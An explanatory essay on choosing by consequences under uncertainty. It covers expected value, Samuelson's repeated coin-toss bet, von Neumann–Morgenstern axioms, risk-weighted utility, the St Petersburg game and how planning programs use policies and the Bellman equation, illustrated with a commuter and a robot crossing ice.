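# Choosing by Consequences When Outcomes Vary: Chance, Foresight and the Value of Actions across Possible Worlds

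## Choosing by consequences when the same act can turn out differently

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, for whom the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of good minus bad, counting everyone equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism*, other versions count goods besides pleasure, such as knowledge, friendship or fairness. Ranking acts by their consequences is straightforward when each act has only one set of consequences, but the same act often has different consequences when it is repeated.

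Suppose a commuter leaves home for the station at eight every working day. Over a hundred mornings, she catches her usual train eighty times and gets to work on time. On fifteen mornings, a closed level crossing makes her miss the train and she arrives half an hour late. On the other five, she arrives an hour late because of a cancellation or a missed connection. She would say she did the same thing every day. The non-determinism that matters for choice is that one action, as the agent describes it, can lead to different outcomes on different occasions.

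### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation may come from chance in the world itself. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and on the standard readings of quantum mechanics, no further fact about the atom settles whether it will. If a signal failure was caused by such an event, even someone who knew everything about the world at eight o'clock could not have known it would happen.

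Much more of the variation probably comes from details that the commuter cannot see or control. A freight train that left its depot at 7:40 will close the crossing at 8:12. The train is already on its way when she picks up her keys, and she cannot know that it will delay her.

She can also add variation herself, for instance by tossing a coin at the corner to decide between two routes. Unlike the variation that comes from chance and hidden detail, this randomness is under her control, and she can remove it. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) allows for such randomness by defining a policy as a probability distribution over actions for each situation, from which the agent draws at random. A rule that always picks the same action in the same situation is the special case in which one action has all the probability.

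### What a repetition holds fixed

No two mornings are alike, so "the same act again" has to mean the same act under some description. "Leaving at eight" holds the time and destination fixed but lets the weather, the traffic and the trains vary. A narrower description can give a different figure. If ten of the hundred mornings were wet Mondays, and she was late on five of them, her record is 80% on time for mornings in general but 50% for wet Mondays. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) illustrates it with a man's probability of living to eighty, which differs according to whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. A reasonable answer for someone making a decision is to hold fixed whatever she knows when she decides, so if she can see that it is a wet Monday, she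 would use the 50% figure.

In a deterministic world, where the complete state at one time and the laws allow only one future, holding everything fixed would remove the variation. Yet such a world can still look non-deterministic to anyone who describes it coarsely. In *Emergent Chance* (2015), the philosopher Christian List and the mathematician Marcus Pivato prove this with a small example, a system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the system doubles the number and, if the original number was above ½, subtracts the result from 2. Nothing in this rule is random, so a system that starts at 1/7 always runs through 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on.

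Now suppose an observer records only a letter, A when the number is at most ½ and B when it is larger. The run from 1/7 gives A, A, B, B. A run from 1/5 goes through 2/5, 4/5 and 2/5, which gives A, A, B, A. The two records match for the first three letters and differ at the fourth. Any record, however long, can continue with either letter. The starting numbers that produce each possible record of a given length also fill intervals of equal size, so the natural probabilities for the letters are those of a fair coin. Some branching remains even with a finer description, as long as the observer sorts the numbers into finitely many bins.

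Human descriptions of actions are much coarser than descriptions of physical states. *Free will, determinism and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2015), an LSE discussion of List's work, gives the example of a hungry person with some bread and cheese. An enormous number of physical states fit that description. Some lead to a cheese sandwich, and others to the person putting the sandwich down and opening a packet of oatcakes. "Leaving for the station at eight" is a similarly coarse description. Coarse description can also have the opposite effect and turn an indeterministic system into a deterministic one, as List and Pivato note in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics and the philosophy of science* (2015).

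### Three kinds of probability

For the purpose of choosing, an action is something the agent can decide to do, described as she would describe it when deciding. An outcome is what follows from the action, described in as much detail as affects its value. A possible world is a complete way things could be, including all of history. An outcome such as "arrives half an hour late" therefore holds in many possible worlds, which differ in other details, like what the driver had for breakfast.

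The "probability" of such an outcome can mean at least three things. Chance is a feature of the world that does not depend on what anyone believes. Credence is a person's degree of belief. Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whether or not anyone's beliefs match it, though some philosophers doubt that it exists. If the commuter is certain that she never misses the train, despite her record over a hundred mornings, her credence in arriving on time is 1 while the evidential probability is near 0.8. Her record is evidence about the chance but can differ from it, just as a fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten.

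Chance and credence can differ, as a pair of dice shows. On List and Pivato's account, the chance of two ones is 1/36 before the throw. After the throw, with the dice behind a barrier, the chance is either 0 or 1 because the result is settled, but a person who cannot see the dice should still have a credence of 1/36. On their test, a probability reflects only ignorance if complete information about the past, at the chosen level of description, would change it to 0 or 1. David Lewis's Principal Principle links chance and credence: someone who knows that the chance of an event is x should have a credence of x in it, unless she has information about the outcome beyond its chance, such as a glimpse of the result.

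Philosophers dispute whether a deterministic world contains any chances between 0 and 1. Lewis held that it does not, and that all probability in such a world reflects ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Hoefer thinks that there may be chances for the punctuality of trains without any law of nature about trains. List and Pivato argue that the sceptic mixes two levels of description by using exact physical states to fix the probability of a coarsely described event. Their reply assumes that such a probability may depend only on other coarsely described facts, and anyone who rejects that rule can again assign the event a probability of 0 or 1. List and Pivato also grant that the reasons for using coarse descriptions may lie entirely in human limitations. They therefore defend only chance relative to a level of description, which is a weaker claim than the one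 Lewis denied. The dispute makes little difference to the commuter's decision, because she has to use coarse descriptions either way, but it makes more difference to which act counts as right.

### The expected value of leaving at eight

The usual way to compare acts with several possible outcomes is to average. The expected value of an act a is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of the probability of the outcome given the act times the value of the outcome:

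EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

We can apply this to the commuter by measuring value in minutes lost and supposing that her alternative is to leave at ten to eight. She would then lose ten minutes of sleep every day but be late less often.

| Outcome | Leaving at 8:00: probability | Value | Leaving at 7:50: probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 | −10 |
| Half an hour late | 0.15 | −30 | 0.03 | −40 |
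| An hour late | 0.05 | −60 | 0.02 | −70 |
| Expected value | | −7.5 | | −12.1 |

On an ordinary day, leaving at eight has the higher expected value. On the morning of an examination, when arriving an hour late might be as bad as losing 600 minutes, the same probabilities give −34.5 for eight o'clock and −22.9 for ten to eight, so she should leave at ten to eight. Tossing a coin between the two times on an ordinary day would give −9.8, halfway between their expected values. A random mixture of acts can never have a higher expected value than the best act in it, unless the randomness itself does some good, for example by making the choice harder for an opponent to predict.

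She never loses exactly 7.5 minutes on any actual morning, so we need an argument for letting the average guide a single choice. The case of a favourable bet offered once will test that argument. The table also leaves out everything that happens after she reaches the office. In principle the consequences of an act include everything that follows from it, so Card and Smith write a version of the formula that sums over all future times, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 for later ones. With a factor of 0 only the immediate results count, and with a factor of 1 the distant future counts as much as tomorrow.

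### Actual results and expected results

The formula doesn't specify which kind of probability P is, and consequentialists disagree about it. According to objective consequentialism, an act's rightness depends on its actual results or chances, whatever the agent knows. According to subjective consequentialism, it depends on the results to expect given the agent's beliefs or evidence.

PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, a guide edited by the philosopher Douglas Portmore, describes a bet. A die lies under a cup, six facing up, but the player does not know this. She can pay six dollars to lift the cup, and she wins twelve if the die shows a six. She should pay by the objective standard, because she will come out six dollars ahead, but not by the subjective standard, because a one-in-six probability of winning twelve dollars has an expected value of only two.

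If nobody had thrown the die yet, the objective view would split into two versions. If chances determine which act is right, she should keep her money, as on the subjective view, because the chance of a six is 1/6. If actual results determine it, the right act depends on how the die will land, and in an indeterministic world, if she never plays, there may be no fact about how it would have landed (a difficulty that arises again with the coin that was never tossed). In a deterministic world the two versions agree, unless there are coarse chances of the kind List and Pivato defend.

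The standard objection to judging acts by their actual results relies on cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Judged by actual results, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and add that she is not to blame, since she could not have foreseen the accident. Others change the standard, but must choose among several replacements. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he fails to notice the rot. He acted wrongly if the consequences he could have foreseen count, but not if only those he foresaw do. His son Don, too young to know that rotten meat makes people ill, gives some to his sister. Don could not have foreseen the result, but it was objectively likely, so he still acted wrongly by an objective standard based on chances. It seems odd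 to hold a child to that standard, but equally odd to tell Don that feeding her the meat was right.

### A standard of rightness and a method of deciding

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, used "subjective consequentialism" in a different sense, for the view that an agent should consciously work out, at each choice, which act would do the most good. That view describes a method of deciding, whereas the subjective view that Bob's and Don's cases test is a standard of rightness, which an act must meet however the agent came to choose it.

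Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) argued that critics who dismiss the theory as impractical confuse a standard for which acts are right with a method for deciding what to do. Nobody can calculate all the effects of every act, but Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick did not ask people to. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not solve equations before they swing. Constant calculation may not even be the best way to reach a goal. An investor who wants the highest total return may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

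Railton gives further reasons for not calculating. Some emergencies leave no time to deliberate, and some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to think about. Deliberation can also lead to a regress, because one would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that how long to spend on that decision. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" avoids the regress by developing habits that tend to produce good results and following them without much thought. The commuter who leaves at eight out of habit may therefore be doing what the standard requires.

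Some critics reply that a standard serves no purpose if people ignore it when they decide. The usual answer is that people can still use it to choose and correct their habits. This seems right, but the commuter needs some forecast of what leaving at eight usually leads to before she can tell that it is a good habit, even if she does not have to calculate every day.

The cases of the repeated bet, the game-playing program and the doctor with two drugs all raise the question of how to choose, given such forecasts. One answer is to average over the possible outcomes, and each case challenges that answer in a different way. A second question is how far ahead anyone can foresee consequences at all, whether in the weather, in a market for songs or over centuries. One could shorten the task by defining an act's consequences as only those effects that follow without a coincidence or later voluntary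 act in between. If a friend stabs her husband with the steak knives she got as a present, his death would then not be a consequence of the gift. Few consequentialists have accepted this definition, and most count everything that would not have happened without the act. Averaging also raises a final question, because an act's expected value adds up goods and harms from possible worlds of which, on the ordinary view, only one will ever be actual. It is not obvious that what happens in the others should affect the moral value of what someone does in this one.

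## A favourable bet offered once and a hundred times

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered his lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. Each could name a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson recalled that one of them, a distinguished scholar, refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain". But he was willing to take a hundred such bets, since over that many tosses he was virtually sure to come out ahead.

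He was right about the hundred tosses. A single toss has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of $150. The expected gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but if the tosses are independent, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. A hundred tosses have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500, so he would lose money only if his side came up 33 times or fewer. The probability of that is about 0.04% (one in 2,300). The most he could lose is $10,000, and the probability of losing that much is 1 in 2^100.

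Samuelson still thought his colleague had made a mistake, because the two answers conflict with a theory the colleague said he accepted.

### Why refusing one toss can rule out a hundred

The theory is that a rational person maximises expected utility. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person, and it need not rise in proportion to money. An extra $100 usually adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one.

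Suppose the colleague would refuse the single toss however rich or poor he was. Now imagine that he has signed up for a hundred tosses and that 99 are over. Whatever he has won or lost by then, he would rather skip the last toss, because it is a single toss and he refuses those at any level of wealth. He must therefore prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none at all. In symbols, with U for utility, X for the result of one toss and Wₙ for his wealth after n tosses, if E[U(w + X)] < U(w) at every wealth w, then

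E[U(W₁₀₀)] < E[U(W₉₉)] < … < E[U(W₁)] < U(W₀)

The proof assumes that the tosses are independent and that he cares only about his final wealth. It also assumes that he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach before the last toss, from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series might be worth taking if single tosses became acceptable at higher wealth.

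That last assumption is much stronger than it looks. If he refuses the toss, then gaining $200 adds less utility than losing $100 takes away. Provided that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $300 range must be worth less than half as much to him as a dollar at the bottom. If he refuses at every level of wealth, the worth of a dollar more than halves with each further $300. All the money in the world would then add less utility than $600 would if each dollar kept its present worth (300 + 150 + 75 and so on). Losing $450 would take away more utility than that, because each of the first $300 he lost would be worth at least as much as a dollar is now, and each of the other $150 at least twice as much. He would therefore have to refuse a coin toss that might cost him $450, even if the prize was a billion dollars.

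Hardly anyone is that cautious, and the economist Matthew Rabin pointed out that diminishing utility implies people should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, reached a similar verdict on the colleague. The paper uses a standard family of utility functions in which people mind a given bet less as they get richer. The functions differ only in one number, which measures risk aversion. Someone with total wealth of $10,001, just enough to survive a hundred losses, would refuse the single toss only if that number was above 48, but would accept the hundred only if it was below about 8.5, so nobody with these preferences could give both of the colleague's answers. Empirical estimates of the number are well below 8.5, so Whelan concluded that refusing the single toss was probably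 the mistake.

Repetition can still make a good bet worse for someone poor. In Whelan's calculations, a person whose risk aversion is 2 needs wealth of at least $401 to accept one toss and at least $1,103 to accept eleven. The colleague could have avoided this problem by asking for smaller bets as well as more of them. Samuelson pointed out that a hundred tosses at $2 against $1 are a different offer from a hundred at the original stakes. Their expected gain is $50, the same as for the single original toss, but their standard deviation is $15 instead of $150, and the bettor can't lose more than $100. An insurance company lowers the risk to each owner in the same way, by dividing its ships among more owners. Insuring more ships without adding owners increases its largest possible loss.

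### How other people answer

The colleague's answers are common. Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms* (2025), put both offers to 506 Americans online as hypothetical choices. The single toss was accepted by 25% and the hundred tosses by 49%, so at least 23% must have refused the single toss but accepted the hundred. It seems harder to explain why half of them refused a series that loses money once in 2,300 times. The question was one of 17 older problems that the study repeated. According to Chambers (2025), in *Mental accounting under the microscope*, 11 held up, three gave mixed results and three failed.

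One explanation is that people judge a series by a single toss and never work out what the tosses add up to. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky tested this in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992). They asked one group of students whether they would play a gamble five times, with an equal chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500 each time, and 63% said yes. Another group saw the same five plays as a list of possible totals, from a 3% chance of winning $10,000 to a 3% chance of losing $2,500, and 83% said yes.

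Klos (2013), in *Myopic loss aversion*, repeated the experiment with German students and found the same difference, 75% against 92%. The difference vanished when Klos asked other students to name the sum of money that would be as good as the gamble, perhaps because having to name a figure makes people think about the total. On average they named €2,988 for the five plays and €2,954 for the list. Both sums are below the expected gain of €3,750, so these students were still somewhat averse to risk.

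Results with investments have been less stable. In *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999), Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked university staff to divide retirement savings between stocks and bonds for thirty years. Staff who saw a chart of past one-year returns put 42% into stocks. Others saw a chart of annual returns over thirty years, simulated 10,000 times by drawing past one-year returns at random, and put 82% into stocks. In Klos's repetition the figures were 58% and 65%. Klos also reports a 2012 experiment by John Beshears and colleagues, in which people invested $325 of real money for a year and the form of the chart made no difference. That experiment suggests that the original effect was unusually large, although it isn't a close test of the thirty-year choice.

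Some of the caution may come from errors about probability. Klos, Weber and Weber (2005), in *Investment decisions and time horizon*, found that people overestimate how likely a repeated gamble is to end in a loss. Many people also ignore links between choices they face together. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, gave people linked decisions about investments, shopping and sharing money, and found that 74% were best described as taking each decision separately. These findings don't settle how anyone ought to choose, but they weaken the case for trusting the colleague's first reaction. People who see the whole distribution tend to like the series more, and they could treat a single toss as part of a series too.

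### What the long run justifies

The colleague appealed to the law of large numbers. In its basic form, as the number of independent repetitions grows, the probability that their average lies close to the expected value approaches 1. The standard deviation of his average gain per toss would be $15 after a hundred tosses and $1.50 after ten thousand. His total gain would become less predictable in dollars, with its standard deviation rising from $1,500 to $15,000, but the expected total would grow faster.

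This gives a clear reason to maximise expected value in a choice that someone faces many times, such as the commuter's choice of when to leave home. It does not directly support doing so for a toss offered only once. A defender can reply that a life contains many favourable risks of different kinds, and that the law also covers independent risks that differ, as long as a few of them don't dominate the total. Someone who always accepts small favourable bets will then almost certainly end up richer than someone who always refuses them. I find nothing wrong with this reply for a $100 toss, but it does not work for a stake so large that later gains could never make up for losing it.

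The law also fails when the risks are correlated. If all hundred bets depended on the same toss, the colleague would win $20,000 or lose $10,000 with equal probability, and a thousand more bets on that toss would not bring his average any closer to $50. Weaker links matter too. For n bets with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

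As n grows, this shrinks towards ρσ² but never below it. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of the colleague's total over a hundred bets would be nearly $5,000, about as large as the expected gain, instead of $1,500. An insurer has this problem if all the houses it covers stand on one flood plain, however many there are.

"I shall probably come out ahead" also cannot serve as a general rule for choosing, because it can rank options in a circle, as Samuelson showed. Suppose bet A has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $1,000, while an independent bet B has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $1,000. A will probably leave someone better off than not betting, and not betting will probably leave her better off than B. Yet B does better than A unless A wins and B loses, so the probability that B does better is 74%.

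### The argument from axioms

A different argument for averaging makes no use of repetition. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern started from a person's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In the usual modern statement there are four conditions:

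- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: she prefers A to B exactly when she prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions, whatever C is.

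The proof also shows how to measure utility. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. By independence, she can replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery, until only the best and worst outcomes remain. The total probability of the best outcome is then the expected utility of the original lottery, and she prefers lotteries with higher expected utility.

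Suppose the colleague would refuse the bet unless his chance of winning the $200 was above 60%. On a scale where losing $100 is 0 and winning $200 is 1, his present wealth has a utility of 0.6 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5, so he refuses. If utility rose evenly with money, his present wealth would have a utility of only 1/3. The difference reflects his aversion to risk, which in this theory appears entirely in the shape of the utility function.

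The great advantage of the axioms over the long-run argument is that they apply to a choice made only once. But the theorem alone does not show that a consequentialist should maximise expected goodness. The numbers in the commuter's table measured how good each outcome was, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are constructed from preferences among lotteries. Someone could satisfy all four axioms while maximising the expected square root of goodness. To conclude that she should maximise expected goodness, one has to add an assumption the axioms do not prove, that goodness and utility are the same quantity up to a choice of scale.

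The axioms are also open to dispute. Transitivity has a familiar defence: someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up where she started, with less money. The defence of independence is that C happens with the same probability whichever mixture she picks, so it should not affect her choice between A and B. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that many people make and that break this axiom. They take $1 million for certain over a gamble with a 10% probability of $5 million, an 89% probability of $1 million and a 1% probability of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% probability of $5 million to an 11% probability of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% share that both options have in common, $1 million in one case and nothing in the other. (Independence also faces an objection from fairness, which belongs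 with the case of one kidney and two patients.)

### Giving weight to risk itself

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), risk aversion is one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), responds to it by giving up independence and allowing a person to care about the spread of outcomes as well as their utilities. For a bet with a worse outcome x and a better outcome y, where y has probability p, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

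REU = u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

The function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a possible improvement on the worst outcome gets a weight smaller than its probability. With more than two outcomes, one starts with the utility of the worst and adds each successive increase in utility, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

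This theory can make sense of the colleague's choices. Suppose his utility is measured in dollars and r(p) = p². The single toss is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so he refuses it at every level of wealth. The hundred tosses are worth about $4,150, because the spread of their total is small compared with the expected gain of $5,000, so he accepts them. Samuelson's proof does not apply to him, since he does not maximise expected utility.

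The main reply to Buchak uses a version of Samuelson's reasoning. Suppose the colleague may stop after any toss. He would refuse the hundredth, since it is a single toss. Knowing this, he would see the ninety-ninth as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. He would end up with nothing, though he values the full series at $4,150, and would pay a large sum to anyone who could force him to play every toss. An expected-utility maximiser never needs to pay to restrict her own later choices.

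He could avoid the loss by adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it. But as the philosopher Johanna Thoma argued in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), someone who chooses whole plans should include the many other risks in her life, and Buchak's theory then recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility. So there seems to be little support for refusing one $100 toss. The theories' recommendations can still differ for a single risk large enough to outweigh the others in her life.

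### A bet that multiplies

So far the player has won or lost a fixed sum on each toss. Now suppose she stakes all her wealth each time, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. After two rounds, though, a starting dollar has become $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 or $0.36, so she has lost money in three cases out of four.

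After a hundred rounds, her expected wealth is 1.05^100, or about 131, times her stake. Her median wealth, which results from fifty heads and fifty tails, is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, times her stake. She needs at least 56 heads to end ahead, which has a probability of about 14%. More than half of her expected wealth comes from outcomes with at least 71 heads, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 62,000.

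The player's wealth is typically multiplied each round by the geometric average of the two factors, √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5%. In *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argues that this average is the one that matters to her. The expected value is the mean wealth of a huge crowd of people who each play all the rounds once, but she is one person, and her losses carry over from round to round. Peters therefore proposes that people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. They would then refuse this bet even if they had no psychological dislike of risk.

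Economists reply that expected utility theory never required anyone to maximise expected money. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses the bet for the same numerical reason, because maximising expected log wealth is the same as maximising the geometric average. Samuelson had also discussed such bets long before. A teaching sheet by Fight Finance gives an example from 1971 that pays $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar, with an arithmetic average of 1.5 and a geometric average of 0.9.

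The disagreement becomes clearer if the player can choose how much to stake. Staking a quarter of her wealth each time gives the fastest long-run growth, and her median wealth after a hundred rounds is then about 1.86 times her starting wealth. Gamblers and investors call this way of sizing bets the Kelly rule. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) notes that it implicitly assumes logarithmic utility. A more cautious person, with a risk aversion of 2 in Whelan's family of functions, would stake only about an eighth. Over enough rounds she will almost certainly end up behind the Kelly bettor. Samuelson argued that this doesn't show she is mistaken, because she may care more about how badly the unlucky runs end.

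The economists seem to have the stronger case about a single choice. Peters's growth rate describes what almost certainly happens over many rounds, because the law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth. This is another long-run argument, so it has the same difficulty with a bet made only once. But Peters is right that an expected value can be a very poor guide to what will happen to one person whose gains and losses compound.

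Some people would go further and take the geometric average of moral value. Suppose that an act has a 51% probability of creating a second populated Earth and a 49% probability of destroying this one. If each Earth has the same value, the act has an expected value of 1.02 Earths, slightly more than doing nothing. Its geometric average is zero, because one possible outcome has a value of zero. Under the geometric rule, one should refuse the gamble, as most people probably would.

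The same feature makes the rule hard to accept in general. Any act with the slightest probability of a worthless outcome scores zero, however good its other outcomes are, which violates the continuity axiom. The rule also has no sensible way to combine good outcomes with outcomes worse than nothing. It can even go against everyone's interests. If the last thousand people alive must choose between a 51% probability that all of them survive and a certainty that a random 500 do, the geometric rule favours the second option, though it gives each person a 50% chance of surviving rather than 51%. Moral gains also don't usually compound as reinvested money does. A doctor who saves ten patients this year does not multiply the number she can save next year, and where results add up instead of multiplying, the long-run argument favours the ordinary average.

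### An infinite expectation

The ordinary average has a difficulty of its own with very large prizes. In the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in the early eighteenth century, someone tosses a coin until it first comes up heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Each prize is twice as large as the one before but half as likely, so every possible prize adds the same 50 cents to the expected value. There is no limit to the number of possible prizes, so the expected prize is infinite. By the rule of maximising expected money, a player should give everything she owns for one game, though she has a probability of seven in eight of winning $4 or less.

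The game is also a problem for the colleague's reason for liking long series. Samuelson observed that, whatever price a player pays per game, the probability that he comes out ahead approaches 1 as he plays more games. At $1,000 a game, however, he would need on the order of 2^2,000 games before the average prize matched the price, so the long-run guarantee doesn't help a player who would go bankrupt before then.

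A real casino could not pay the larger prizes. If it could pay at most 2^30 dollars, about a billion, the expected prize would be only $16. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, gave a more general answer by averaging the utility of the prizes instead of their size. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth exactly $2 to a player with no other wealth.

Logarithms don't solve the problem for every game, because some games have prizes that grow fast enough to make the expected logarithm infinite too. If any game had infinite expected utility, a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it, with ruin otherwise, would be better than every ordinary outcome, which again violates continuity. Anyone who applies the axioms to games with infinitely many possible prizes must therefore put an upper limit on utility. This is easy to accept for money, since a person can enjoy only so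 much. It is harder to accept for a consequentialist who thinks each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, because then the value of an outcome has no upper limit.

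## A program that plans its moves in a game of chance

Samuelson's colleague knew the odds and the prizes before he chose. Most people have to work out what each option might lead to, and so does a program that plays backgammon. The program is easier to study because its planning consists of separate steps.

The program starts with a description of the present situation. A model predicts the situation that would result from each available act. A scoring rule gives each predicted situation a number, and the program performs the act whose predicted situation has the highest number. A chess program predicts many moves ahead, including the opponent's replies, before it scores anything.

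### Considering an act that never happens

The AI researcher Gary Drescher (2009) argued in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* that a deterministic program can really choose, even though its code and input settle its output in advance. He imagined a virtual world that runs entirely on fixed rules, where an agent has some fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. The agent computes that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It gives the fruit a positive score and the fall a negative one, so it moves right. In his view, choosing is simply a computation of this kind. The result is settled beforehand, as it is when adding up a list of numbers, but the computation still takes place.

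The agent never moves left, but it has to compute what would happen if it did, and this computation is part of why it doesn't fall. It needs only a model that accepts any act as input, so that it can run the model on "left" as well as "right". Whether some fact makes the prediction about "left" true is a separate question, which also arises for a coin that was never tossed. An agent that did nothing because it took the future to be fixed would get less fruit than one that planned.

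*Decisions are not about changing the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a different view, comparing a decision-maker to a passenger with a fake steering wheel who only learns which possible world he is in as the car moves. One commenter replied that real cars have real steering wheels, and that some machines do steer. The commenter seems to be right about Drescher's agent. If the scores for fruit and falling were swapped, the agent would go over the cliff, so its computation, unlike a fake wheel, affects where it goes.

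Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work, uses "consequentialist" for any system that selects acts because it forecasts that they will lead to outcomes it prefers. The term describes a way of deciding and does not imply any ethical view. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist within its narrow domain. Other systems behave similarly without forecasting anything. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may just repeat the movements that won before, and natural selection produced spiders' webs without forecasting that they would catch flies. The difference shows when circumstances change. Natural selection did not adjust at once when people started to use birth control, whereas a planner with an accurate model of the new situation could adjust immediately.

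### A short cut over ice

Suppose a delivery robot can go home by a short path over a frozen pond or by a long path around it. The short path is worth +8 if the ice holds, which has a probability of 0.81, and −50 if it breaks, which has a probability of 0.19. The long path is worth +4 for certain. The expected value of the ice is

0.81 × 8 + 0.19 × (−50) = 6.48 − 9.50 = −3.02

so a planner that averages takes the long path. Other ways of scoring an act with several possible outcomes give different answers:

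| The planner scores each path by its | Ice | Long path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 8 | 4 | Ice |
| Most likely outcome | 8 | 4 | Ice |
| Average outcome | −3.02 | 4 | Long path |
| Worst possible outcome | −50 | 4 | Long path |

A programmer can easily build a best-case planner by accident. A search for any series of events that ends in +8 will find the one in which the ice holds, and will treat the ice holding as one more step in the plan. The worst-case planner makes the right choice here, but it would still avoid the ice if the ice broke only once in a million crossings. The averaging planner chooses the ice when the probability of the ice holding is above 54/58, or about 93%.

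### Why a list of moves is not enough

A plan can be a fixed list of moves in a deterministic world, because a list that worked once will work again from the same starting point. When the world is non-deterministic, the best next move often depends on how the earlier ones turned out, so the planner needs a policy, a rule for choosing a move in each situation that may arise.

Suppose the robot can drive to the edge of the pond and test the ice with a probe. This costs 1 point, and the test always shows whether the ice will hold. No fixed list of moves can use the result, so the best list is still the long path, worth 4. The policy "test the ice, cross if it is sound, and otherwise go round" is worth

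−1 + 0.81 × 8 + 0.19 × 4 = 6.24

The standard way to find the best policy is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who developed it in the 1950s:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all the situations s′ that could come next. The other terms are:

- V(s) is the value of being in situation s, if the agent acts as well as possible from then on.
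- maxₐ means that the agent picks the act a that makes the rest of the expression largest.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that act a in situation s leads to situation s′.
- R(s, a, s′) is the immediate reward or cost of that step.
- γ is the discount factor for later rewards, as in Card and Smith's formula.
- V(s′) is the value of the next situation, which the same equation defines in turn.

We can solve the robot's problem by working backwards with γ = 1. If the test shows sound ice, the robot can choose between 8 and 4, so its position is worth 8. If the test shows weak ice, it can choose between −50 and 4, so its position is worth 4. Testing is therefore worth 6.24 at the start, the same figure as before. The long path is worth 4 and crossing untested is worth −3.02, so testing is the best choice and V(start) = 6.24.

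The policy is better than any list because the robot chooses after it has seen the test result, whereas with a list it has to choose first and accept the average. The best-case planner makes a different mistake by applying the "max" to the state of the ice, which the robot doesn't control, as well as to the robot's own acts.

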